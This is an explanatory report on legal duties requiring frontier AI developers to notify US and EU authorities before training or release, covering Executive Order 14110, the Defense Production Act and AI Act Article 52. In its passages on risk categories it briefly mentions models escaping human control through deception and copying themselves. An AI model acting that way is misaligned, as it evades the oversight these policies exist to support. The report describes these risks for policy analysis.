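# Advance notification duties that let regulators test frontier AI models before release

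## What is an advance notification duty?

An advance notification duty legally requires an AI developer to tell a public authority, by a set time, about a frontier model it is training or plans to release. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The European Union has such a duty in its AI Act. The United States introduced one by executive order in 2023, and in 2026 it adopted a pre-release testing arrangement that is formally voluntary. These measures are meant to let officials examine a very capable model, or at least prepare for it, before it spreads.

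### When a government could find out

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, planned to begin training its next model in November 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that training would start in January at the earliest so that the company had more time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). No particular incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Because training had not begun, there was no model to test when Amodei made the announcement.

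A government could learn of a model as early as the planning stage, because the developer knows roughly how large the training run will be before it starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposed requiring notice when the company commits resources to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

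Training then begins, and for a frontier model it lasts months. During training, the total computation used may pass a threshold set in law. Next, the developer's own staff use the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. After that, the developer may open the model to selected partners, and finally to the public. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that governments used to learn of a model only from the public announcement, unless the company chose to tell them sooner.

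Early registration gives regulators more time, but the developer cannot yet report what the model can do, and many models go through several rounds of development without ever reaching the public. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for national registers of frontier models, weighs this trade-off and settles on registration before public release. It concedes that a model can do harm before then, through loss of control during testing or through theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. That compromise looks riskier now that developers rely so heavily on their strongest models internally.

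### Notification, test results, access, waiting and approval

Debates about these laws often confuse five requirements. Notification means the developer tells an authority that a model exists or is coming. Submission of test results means the developer gives the authority its own findings. Access means officials, or experts working for them, can run, query or inspect the model. A waiting period bars release for a fixed time after notice. Approval, also known as licensing or preclearance, makes release unlawful until the authority gives permission.

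| Instrument | What the authority gets | When the developer may release |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Word of the model | Any time after giving notice |
| Test results | The developer's findings | Any time after filing them |
| Access | The model, to run or inspect | Any time, unless the law adds a wait |
| Waiting period | Time | When the period ends |
| Approval | A decision to make | When the authority says yes |

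A law can have one of these with little or none of the rest. Food facilities that serve the US market must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), giving their name, address, contact details and food categories, as McKernon and colleagues describe. This is only notification, since facilities don't submit safety tests or ask for permission when they register. A duty to hand over findings also need not depend on a launch. SB 53, a Californian law on frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act both require periodic private reports to officials, whether or not a release is near.

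A right of access without notice would let inspectors test any model on a company's servers on a day of their choosing, much as food inspectors visit a restaurant kitchen. Companies can also give access without a law requiring it. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, under a commitment that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes as voluntary.

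A waiting period needs only a notice to start it. A statute could bar release for thirty days while officials hold nothing more than a one-page letter. Approval can work without notice of particular models if the licence covers the company, just as a driving licence covers the driver rather than each journey.

A waiting period differs from an approval requirement in what happens if the regulator does not respond. The US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and if the agency did nothing in that time, the drug could go on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes certifying frontier models much as regulators certify aircraft, defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm may not market a product without the regulator's explicit consent, based on experiments that demonstrate safety. An understaffed regulator therefore lets products through under a waiting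 period but delays them under an approval requirement.

Belfield treated the instruments as stages that a government could move through over the years. Notice of a training run could be followed by a compulsory risk assessment and then by preapproval of the run. Shared test results could be followed by independent tests with access to the model, and eventually by an official decision on release. A legislature can also stop at any stage, and if it requires only notice, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

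### The four parts of a duty

Every notification duty has a trigger, timing, content and consequences. The trigger is what brings the duty into effect, such as passing a threshold of computation, showing a dangerous capability or planning a release. The timing is the deadline and the event from which it runs. The content is what the developer must hand over, from a name and an estimate of size to a full set of test results. The consequences include the penalty for failing to notify and, separately, what the authority may do once it is informed.

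Under the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed, developers would have to register a model by its public release if it exceeded limits based on several measures of size. The limits would be lower for models that specialise in fields such as biology or cyber-attacks. Developers would report the model's size, its training data, the security around it and the results of any evaluations they had made. A developer that failed to register would face a fine set as a percentage of annual turnover, and other companies could use only registered models. The registry would not require a licence or set a mandatory safety standard, so a developer could honestly report alarming test results and still release the model as planned.

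Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a much stronger consequence. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release if the results showed unacceptable danger. Both proposals use the amount of computation as a trigger and would give officials information about the model, but only Amodei's would let them use it to stop a release.

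### Training compute

Most triggers so far are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, because nearly all of these operations are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the Commission study, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second and would complete 1.9 × 10^20 (190 billion billion) in a week at that speed.

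Lawmakers chose training compute as the measure largely because developers can estimate it before training starts. It is also easy to calculate, outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips can help check it, and it roughly tracks capability. Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring the actual risk, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and advised against using them alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

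There are two common ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the speed they actually reach and the time they run. The other starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

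Take a model with 400 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the 2023 US threshold of 10^26, so the training run would trigger a duty only under the EU rules. At a steady pace, it would pass the EU threshold a little over a quarter of the way through. To reach the US threshold, the developer would have to increase both parameters and training tokens by two-thirds, to about 670 billion and 25 trillion. The proposed registry would not have covered this example either, unless the model specialised in a high-risk field, because the registry's general limits were 10^26 FLOP, 100 trillion tokens and one trillion active parameters.

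The numbers are realistic. McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula also matches an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

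The result is approximate and covers only the main training run. The recitals of the EU Act, the explanatory passages before its articles, also count the computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method mattered little while the largest training runs were growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, training runs would grow tenfold, the gap between the EU and US thresholds, in about 20 months.

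### The original case for advance notice

The argument for these duties took shape in 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker than those of 2026. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) started from the difficulty of knowing what a new model can do. Overall performance had tended to improve smoothly with more computation and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, sometimes seemed to improve suddenly. The paper acknowledged that other researchers disputed how real these jumps were. Its practical point, that a developer may not know everything its model can do, holds either way because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything.

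Officials knew even less. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues wrote that governments had to rely on whatever information developers volunteered. Several leading companies had by then promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations (*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024), but companies can drop such promises. Reporting rules looked like a modest remedy. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could consider getting more visibility into the industry immediately, but that licensing was probably warranted only for the riskiest activities and where other approaches seemed inadequate.

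Supporters of the duty also worried about irreversible harm. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Once copies are in circulation, a regulator can fine the developer but cannot get the model back, which is a reason to place the duty before release.

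Another reason for advance notice was to allow time to prepare defences. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to security researchers keeping quiet about a software flaw until the affected company has had time to release a patch. They also wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, which takes time to set up. Even a government with no power over the release can use the warning to strengthen defences. The argument from irreversible harm requires more than warning, because a government that learns a week ahead that a model's weights will become public can keep them private only if it can delay the release or persuade the developer to do so.

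The early proposals acknowledged drawbacks. A government file on the most advanced models would be a target for spies, so Anderljung and colleagues advised officials to collect only what they needed and show it to few people. Notice before release also could not reveal what users would find out later. For example, people discovered only after release that language models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step. The researchers therefore called for oversight to continue once a model was in use.

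A broader objection was that nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were so unclear that early legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic favoured disclosure laws in that period, to gather evidence for stricter rules later. By 2026 Amodei had concluded that disclosure was no longer enough. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

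## What did the 2023 US order make developers report?

President Joe Biden created the US notification duty on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or showed an intent to do so. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already promised the White House that July to develop AI in a safe, secure and transparent way. Biden's order did not require a licence, but a stricter plan was before Congress. According to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed that developers register with a new federal agency, which could then issue licences.

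### Who had to report, and on what

The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that work across a wide range of contexts. A model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Developers could not avoid the duty by adding safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

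Developers had to tell the government about any training they were doing or planning, and how they were protecting it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

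The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidance on red-teaming within 270 days. Until then, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
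- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

This interim wording covered tests the company had already conducted, so a company that had never tested its model on biological weapons had no such results to share. According to Boak (2024), in *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*, companies had agreed on categories of safety test when reporting began but did not yet have to follow a common standard. The results officials received from two companies might therefore have come from quite different tests.

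Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. That part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

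### The interim thresholds

The definition of a dual-use model depended on capability, which nobody can measure before training. Biden therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim ones based on computation. The rule Commerce proposed in September 2024 kept most of the interim conditions.

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
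| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | The same threshold, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | One data centre, links above 100 gigabits per second, capacity of 10^20 operations per second | No single-site condition, links above 300 gigabits per second, capacity above 10^20 operations per second |

Both versions counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not stay below the limit by changing the number format.

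The threshold for models of biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, was a thousand times lower than the general one. A specialised model could presumably help someone design a pathogen even if it were smaller than a leading chatbot. These models fitted the order's own definition badly, because it required a model to be applicable across a wide range of contexts, and a model that handles only proteins hardly is.

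The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was also high, equivalent to about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, or in about a month at 40% of that speed. A developer could also pass the model threshold by training for longer on a smaller cluster, and would then have to report the model but not the cluster.

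Few models, if any, had reached 10^26 operations when the duty began, so it was mainly a way to learn about the next generation of models. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), Commerce wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that zero to 15 companies passed either the model or the cluster threshold.

### Reports without access or a waiting period

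Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Section 4.2 did not guarantee this, because it set no deadline tied to release and required no pause after a report. Officials received the company's account of its own tests, but had no right under the order to run the model and check the results. The order also did not define a result bad enough to keep a model off the market.

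The government got access to models through separate, voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test major models before and after release.

Developers faced penalties for failing to report. The statute that Biden relied on set a maximum fine of $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which describes a bill to raise it to $100,000. Even the higher fine is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the statute also provides for criminal penalties.

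### The Defense Production Act

A president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to impose a duty like this one. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organise American industry for the Korean War. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, he relied on Title VII, which contains the power to gather information, rather than on the Act's core compulsion power. That power, in Title I, lets the president make companies give priority to government contracts.

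Under section 705, in Title VII, the president may demand reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Commerce had long used it to survey particular industries, including AI in 1994.

Commerce argued in the proposed rule that AI models were becoming part of the defence industry's equipment, and that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software already used them. It said the government therefore needed to know who was building the most capable models, whether these were reliable enough for defence work, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also needed to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons. That last reason comes closest to the public-safety case for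 advance notice, while the others concern the supply of models for defence. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* raised the possibility that the information would lead to government funding for new models.

### Did the Act allow it?

Critics objected that Biden was using an industrial emergency law to regulate software. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) conceded that Section 705 is broad, but argued that the president may use it only to administer the Act, which exists to secure goods and services that the national defence needs. Earlier presidents had used the Act for minerals, energy projects, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports would do more to inform future regulation than to aid production.

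Mehra also thought the order might fail under the major questions doctrine, which makes US courts hesitate to read sweeping new powers into old or general statutes unless Congress clearly granted them. In a related precedent, *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear link between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the reporting duty in section 4.2. Mehra quotes passages about fraud, discrimination, job losses and the labelling of AI-generated content to show that Biden was pursuing general social aims, but those passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. The reporting duty concerns matters much closer to defence, such as biological weapons, software exploits and the theft of model weights.

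The critics' point about future regulation is harder to dismiss because supporters made it too. Bullock (2024) defended the rule's legality in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* and welcomed it as a first step in regulating frontier models. If Commerce was collecting the information mainly to help regulate frontier models, critics could fairly ask what that had to do with defence production.

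Bullock answered the legal objection from the text of the Act. Congress has expanded the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security, energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes well outside arms production, including supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Nothing in section 705 limits the government to one-off surveys, although it had mostly used the power that way. Bullock granted that critics could reasonably call the new use bad policy, but thought they would struggle to show it was unlawful.

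No court decided the question. The wording of section 705 better supports Bullock's argument for a duty to report, particularly one limited to security risks. Mehra came close to accepting this, suggesting that courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to counter foreign threats. They therefore disagreed mainly about the purpose of the reports and how closely the order had to tie them to defence.

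The choice of statute also limited how far the duty could be extended. The power to inspect property might have supported a demand to examine a model directly, though Biden's order made no such demand. The power to gather information does not include a power to forbid a release, so a waiting period or a licence would have needed another legal basis.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the government had compelled developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security later described this first round as a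 pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

In September the Bureau proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would email the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October if they had started, or planned to start within six months, a training run or cluster above the thresholds. The Bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and 7 days to answer any request for clarification. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report.

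The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order but could go beyond them. The proposal defined training to include both pretraining and fine-tuning, the later rounds that adjust a model's behaviour. The Bureau expected reporting to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies reported.

The timetable would have given officials advance warning of most large training runs. Because notices were due quarterly, officials would have learned of a run planned well in advance three to six months before it started. For example, a company that had long planned to start a run on 1 September 2025 would have had to include it in its notice of 15 April, four and a half months ahead. But a company that decided on 20 April to start training in May would not have had to report the run until 15 July, after it had begun.

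The timetable was much less suited to getting test results before a launch. Suppose the same company finished its red-team tests on 20 January 2026 and released the model on 10 February. Even if the Bureau had sent its questions on 22 January, a week after the quarterly notice, the answers would not have been due until 21 February, so the company could have met every deadline and still delivered its results after the release.

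### Too often, or not soon enough

CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year rather than quarterly, and for 60 days to answer follow-up questions. According to Bullock's summary of the comments, Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to respond and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI asked the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to restrict how officials used it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself.

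AI safety groups, by contrast, wanted stronger requirements. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour by their systems within a week of discovering it. Palisade Research proposed that officials interview employees and that companies forecast when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Neither group's proposal would have given officials the model itself, but interviews could have brought out concerns missing from a company's written answers, and forecasts could have given the government time to prepare for capabilities that test results did not yet show.

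The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation opposed the duty's legal basis, arguing that the Defense Production Act was an emergency statute. Its comment did little at first to make a lawsuit more likely. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the duty could sue, and the leading developers seemed unlikely to do so.

### Revocation and the missing record

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the proposed rule. This ended the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could have issued a similar order without a new law from Congress. The Act itself is temporary. Its main powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and in August 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed their next expiry date as 30 September. The Trump administration's own pre-release testing arrangement,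 set up under Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, is formally voluntary.

The public record does not show what developers submitted in 2024. Commerce confirmed that it had collected information through the January survey, but its proposed rule did not name the companies that answered, list their models or summarise their test results. Section 705 bars officials from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence.

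There is no public evidence that any developer delayed, changed or cancelled a release because of a report. Officials may have raised concerns with companies in private, but outsiders cannot tell without the reports or an official account of how the government used them.

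## What must developers tell the EU, and when?

The EU's notification duty took effect on 2 August 2025. It is part of a statute, the AI Act, whereas the 2023 US duty depended on an executive order. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which for a frontier model usually means before training starts. This notice is short and mostly covers the size of the training run. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also send a much fuller report on the model's risks, but they may wait until the day of release or slightly later.

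### Which models require notice

The duty applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Models that can only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather are too narrow to count, even if they were trained with 10^24 FLOP. The same reasoning would probably exclude many of the biological models for which the 2023 US order set a lower threshold.

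Article 51 of the Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much like the US order, Article 51 also sets a compute threshold. Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can adjust this threshold, or add benchmarks to it, as chips and algorithms improve.

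On the Commission's reading, developers currently have to notify it only when a model reaches the compute threshold. If a developer matched the world's best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, its model would have systemic risk by definition. The developer would have to assess and reduce that risk, but on this reading it would not have to notify anyone. Article 52, which contains the duty to notify, could support a broader reading because it refers to the capability condition itself and not just to the compute presumption.

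### Two weeks from what?

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that can notify sooner should do so. The deadline does not depend on the release date, though people sometimes misread the rule as requiring notice two weeks before release.

The misreading may come from the Code of Practice, which does set a deadline two weeks before release. By then, a company that has signed the Code must have completed its safety framework, a document on how it manages its models' risks. It must also complete the framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notice.

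The Act's recital 112, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains why notice is required so early. Developers plan large training runs in advance, and early notice helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate releases and start talking to developers. According to the recital, early notice matters most when a developer plans to release a model as open source, because safeguards are harder to apply after release.

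The Commission based its guidelines on this recital and expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to give notice. If it is below, the developer must track actual and expected computation for as long as the model is in development or use, and give notice if the total passes the threshold or looks likely to.

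It is not settled whether a developer must notify the EU while a model is still in training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping that have not reached the market, and it defines a "provider", the person who must notify, as someone who places a model on the market. A developer could argue from these definitions that it owes nothing during training. But the duty begins when a developer knows the threshold "will be met", which would make little sense if the duty applied only to models already on sale. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

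The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025 and has said it will review them as it gains experience. No revision had appeared on their landing page by May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the publication date as 18 July 2026, which is probably a slip.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip in its examples. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 per day. They pass 10^25 FLOP after about 14.5 days and reach 3.6 × 10^25, the total for the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, after about 52 days.

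Suppose a developer starts training a model on 1 April 2027, passes the threshold on 15 April, finishes training on 23 May and releases the model in the EU on 1 September. The deadline for notice depends on when the developer knew how large the run would be.

| What the developer knew | Start of the two weeks | Latest date for notice |
|---|---|---|
| It planned the full 52 days and made its estimate on 1 March | 1 March | 15 March, 17 days before training starts |
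| It planned 12 days, then decided on 10 April to continue to 52 | 10 April | 24 April, 9 days after the model passes the threshold |
| It did not foresee passing the threshold | 15 April | 29 April, 24 days before training ends |

Frontier developers will nearly always be in the position of the company that planned the full run, because using 20,000 chips for seven weeks takes planning. In that case, officials learn of the model five and a half months before its release. The 12-day run would have used about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP and needed no notice, so the decision to extend it creates the duty.

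Notice can also come after release, although this should be rare. For example, a smaller model's main training run might end at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If fine-tuning over the summer unexpectedly takes the total past 10^25 on 25 August, the two-week notice period ends on 8 September. The developer could put the model on sale on 1 September and give notice a week later, because Article 52 does not require it to postpone the launch until it has given notice.

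Developers can also influence when the two weeks begin. The Commission wants an estimate before the main run but does not specify how long before. If the developer in the table had made its estimate on 31 March, notice would have been due by 14 April, one day before the model passed the threshold. With 100,000 of the same chips, the whole run would have taken about ten days and finished before the notice was due.

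The Commission could reply that the company knew the size of the run when it reserved the chips, and that it should not have waited two weeks in any case. Erben, Negele and colleagues propose requiring notice once a company commits resources to pretraining, which would leave less room for this argument.

### What the notice contains

Developers submit the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold. In practice, the Commission wants the developer's estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. For the model in the timeline, the notice could give the figure 3.6 × 10^25 and a paragraph about the chips, their speed and the length of the run. Article 52 and the guidelines do not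 list test results, safeguards or the planned release date among the notice's contents.

The estimate should include all the computation that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to produce all 100. It must also count the computation used to train any earlier models whose weights it merges into the new one. As under the US rules, changing the number format does not lower the total.

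Some computation does not count, including safety testing and failed experiments. Developers may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model when they use its outputs to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If a developer reports 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be from about 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25. A developer could also make an acceptable estimate of 8 × 10^24, below the threshold for giving notice, when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, above it. This is one reason the Commission tells developers to keep counting during training.

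### Disputing the classification

A developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The most natural argument is that the model is much less capable than the leading ones. The developer should support this with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The European Commission also strongly advises developers to include technical details, such as the number of parameters and how they selected the training data.

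The burden of proof is on the developer. But the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so as those improve, a model must be more capable to count as high-impact. If they keep improving, a model just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has a better chance each year of being excluded from the category. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

As under Biden's order, developers cannot rely on safeguards to avoid the classification. Disputing the classification does not suspend their duties. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the information proves seriously wrong. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it first sends a draft decision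 so that the developer can respond.

### Models the Commission finds itself

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its developer should have given notice but failed to. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the developer may face a fine. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if, under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In that case, the duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, which can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

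Designation is only useful if officials find out about the model some other way. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* gives two possible routes: monitoring by the AI Office and formal alerts from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Both are likely to work better once a model is public than while a company is training it without telling anyone.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, still contains this requirement and shows no amendments from the Digital Omnibus, that year's package of changes to the Act. The Commission does not appear to have published an official list by early December 2026. Without one, outsiders cannot easily tell which models developers have told the Commission about.

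Part of the list may take time to fill. Developers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from that date to give notice. Those with models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### Later versions of the same model

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run, not with any small experiments beforehand. All later development by the same company, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Notice of a planned run can therefore be due before the lifecycle officially begins.

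A developer therefore also does not have to send a new notice for each version of a model it has already reported to the Commission. The developer in the timeline could use another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model further in 2028, more than doubling its total training compute, and sell the result under a new name without notifying the Commission again under Article 52. A model from a new pretraining run above the threshold would need its own notice, even if it were a smaller improvement.

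The rule is stricter when another company modifies the model. If that company uses more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission treats it as responsible for a new model. For the model in the timeline, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must send a notice. A company that cannot know or estimate the original training compute can use a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

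The Commission chose this fraction because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes by others will affect the risks. It can assess the risks of its own changes, and the Act requires it to do so throughout the model's life. But Article 52 alone does not require it to tell the Commission when a new version is coming.

### The Safety and Security Model Report

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, fills part of this gap. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how signatories should manage systemic risk. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment and write a Safety and Security Model Report. Placing on the market is the EU term for first making a model available in the Union, for example through a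 chatbot, a download or a paid service for software developers.

The report must contain:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it and how people have used it so far, including any use in developing other models;
- a detailed case that its risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, how the developer ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
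- the safety and security measures in place, including the limitations of the safety measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not involving any;
- a broad outline of plans to develop the model over the next six months.

This is much more than companies had to provide under the interim US rules of 2023. The random samples are particularly useful because officials can often tell from a transcript whether a model failed a biology test for lack of knowledge or because it refused to answer, which they can't tell from its score.

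Signatories must give the AI Office access to the report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact it only where national security law requires them to. For the model in the timeline, the deadline is 1 September, so the AI Office may receive the report on the same day customers get the model.

A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can also deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must then send an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how the model might change the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the section with the full evaluation results. In the example, the AI Office could receive the developer's reasoning on 1 September and the full results on 22 September.

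The Code goes furthest beyond Article 52 in its rules on updates. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier case for acceptable risk, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change. It must share the updated report with the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Exceptions apply, for instance when a model's abilities have not changed or a stronger model will replace it within a month.

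### Signatories and everyone else

The signatories the Commission named in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which requires Model Reports. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported.

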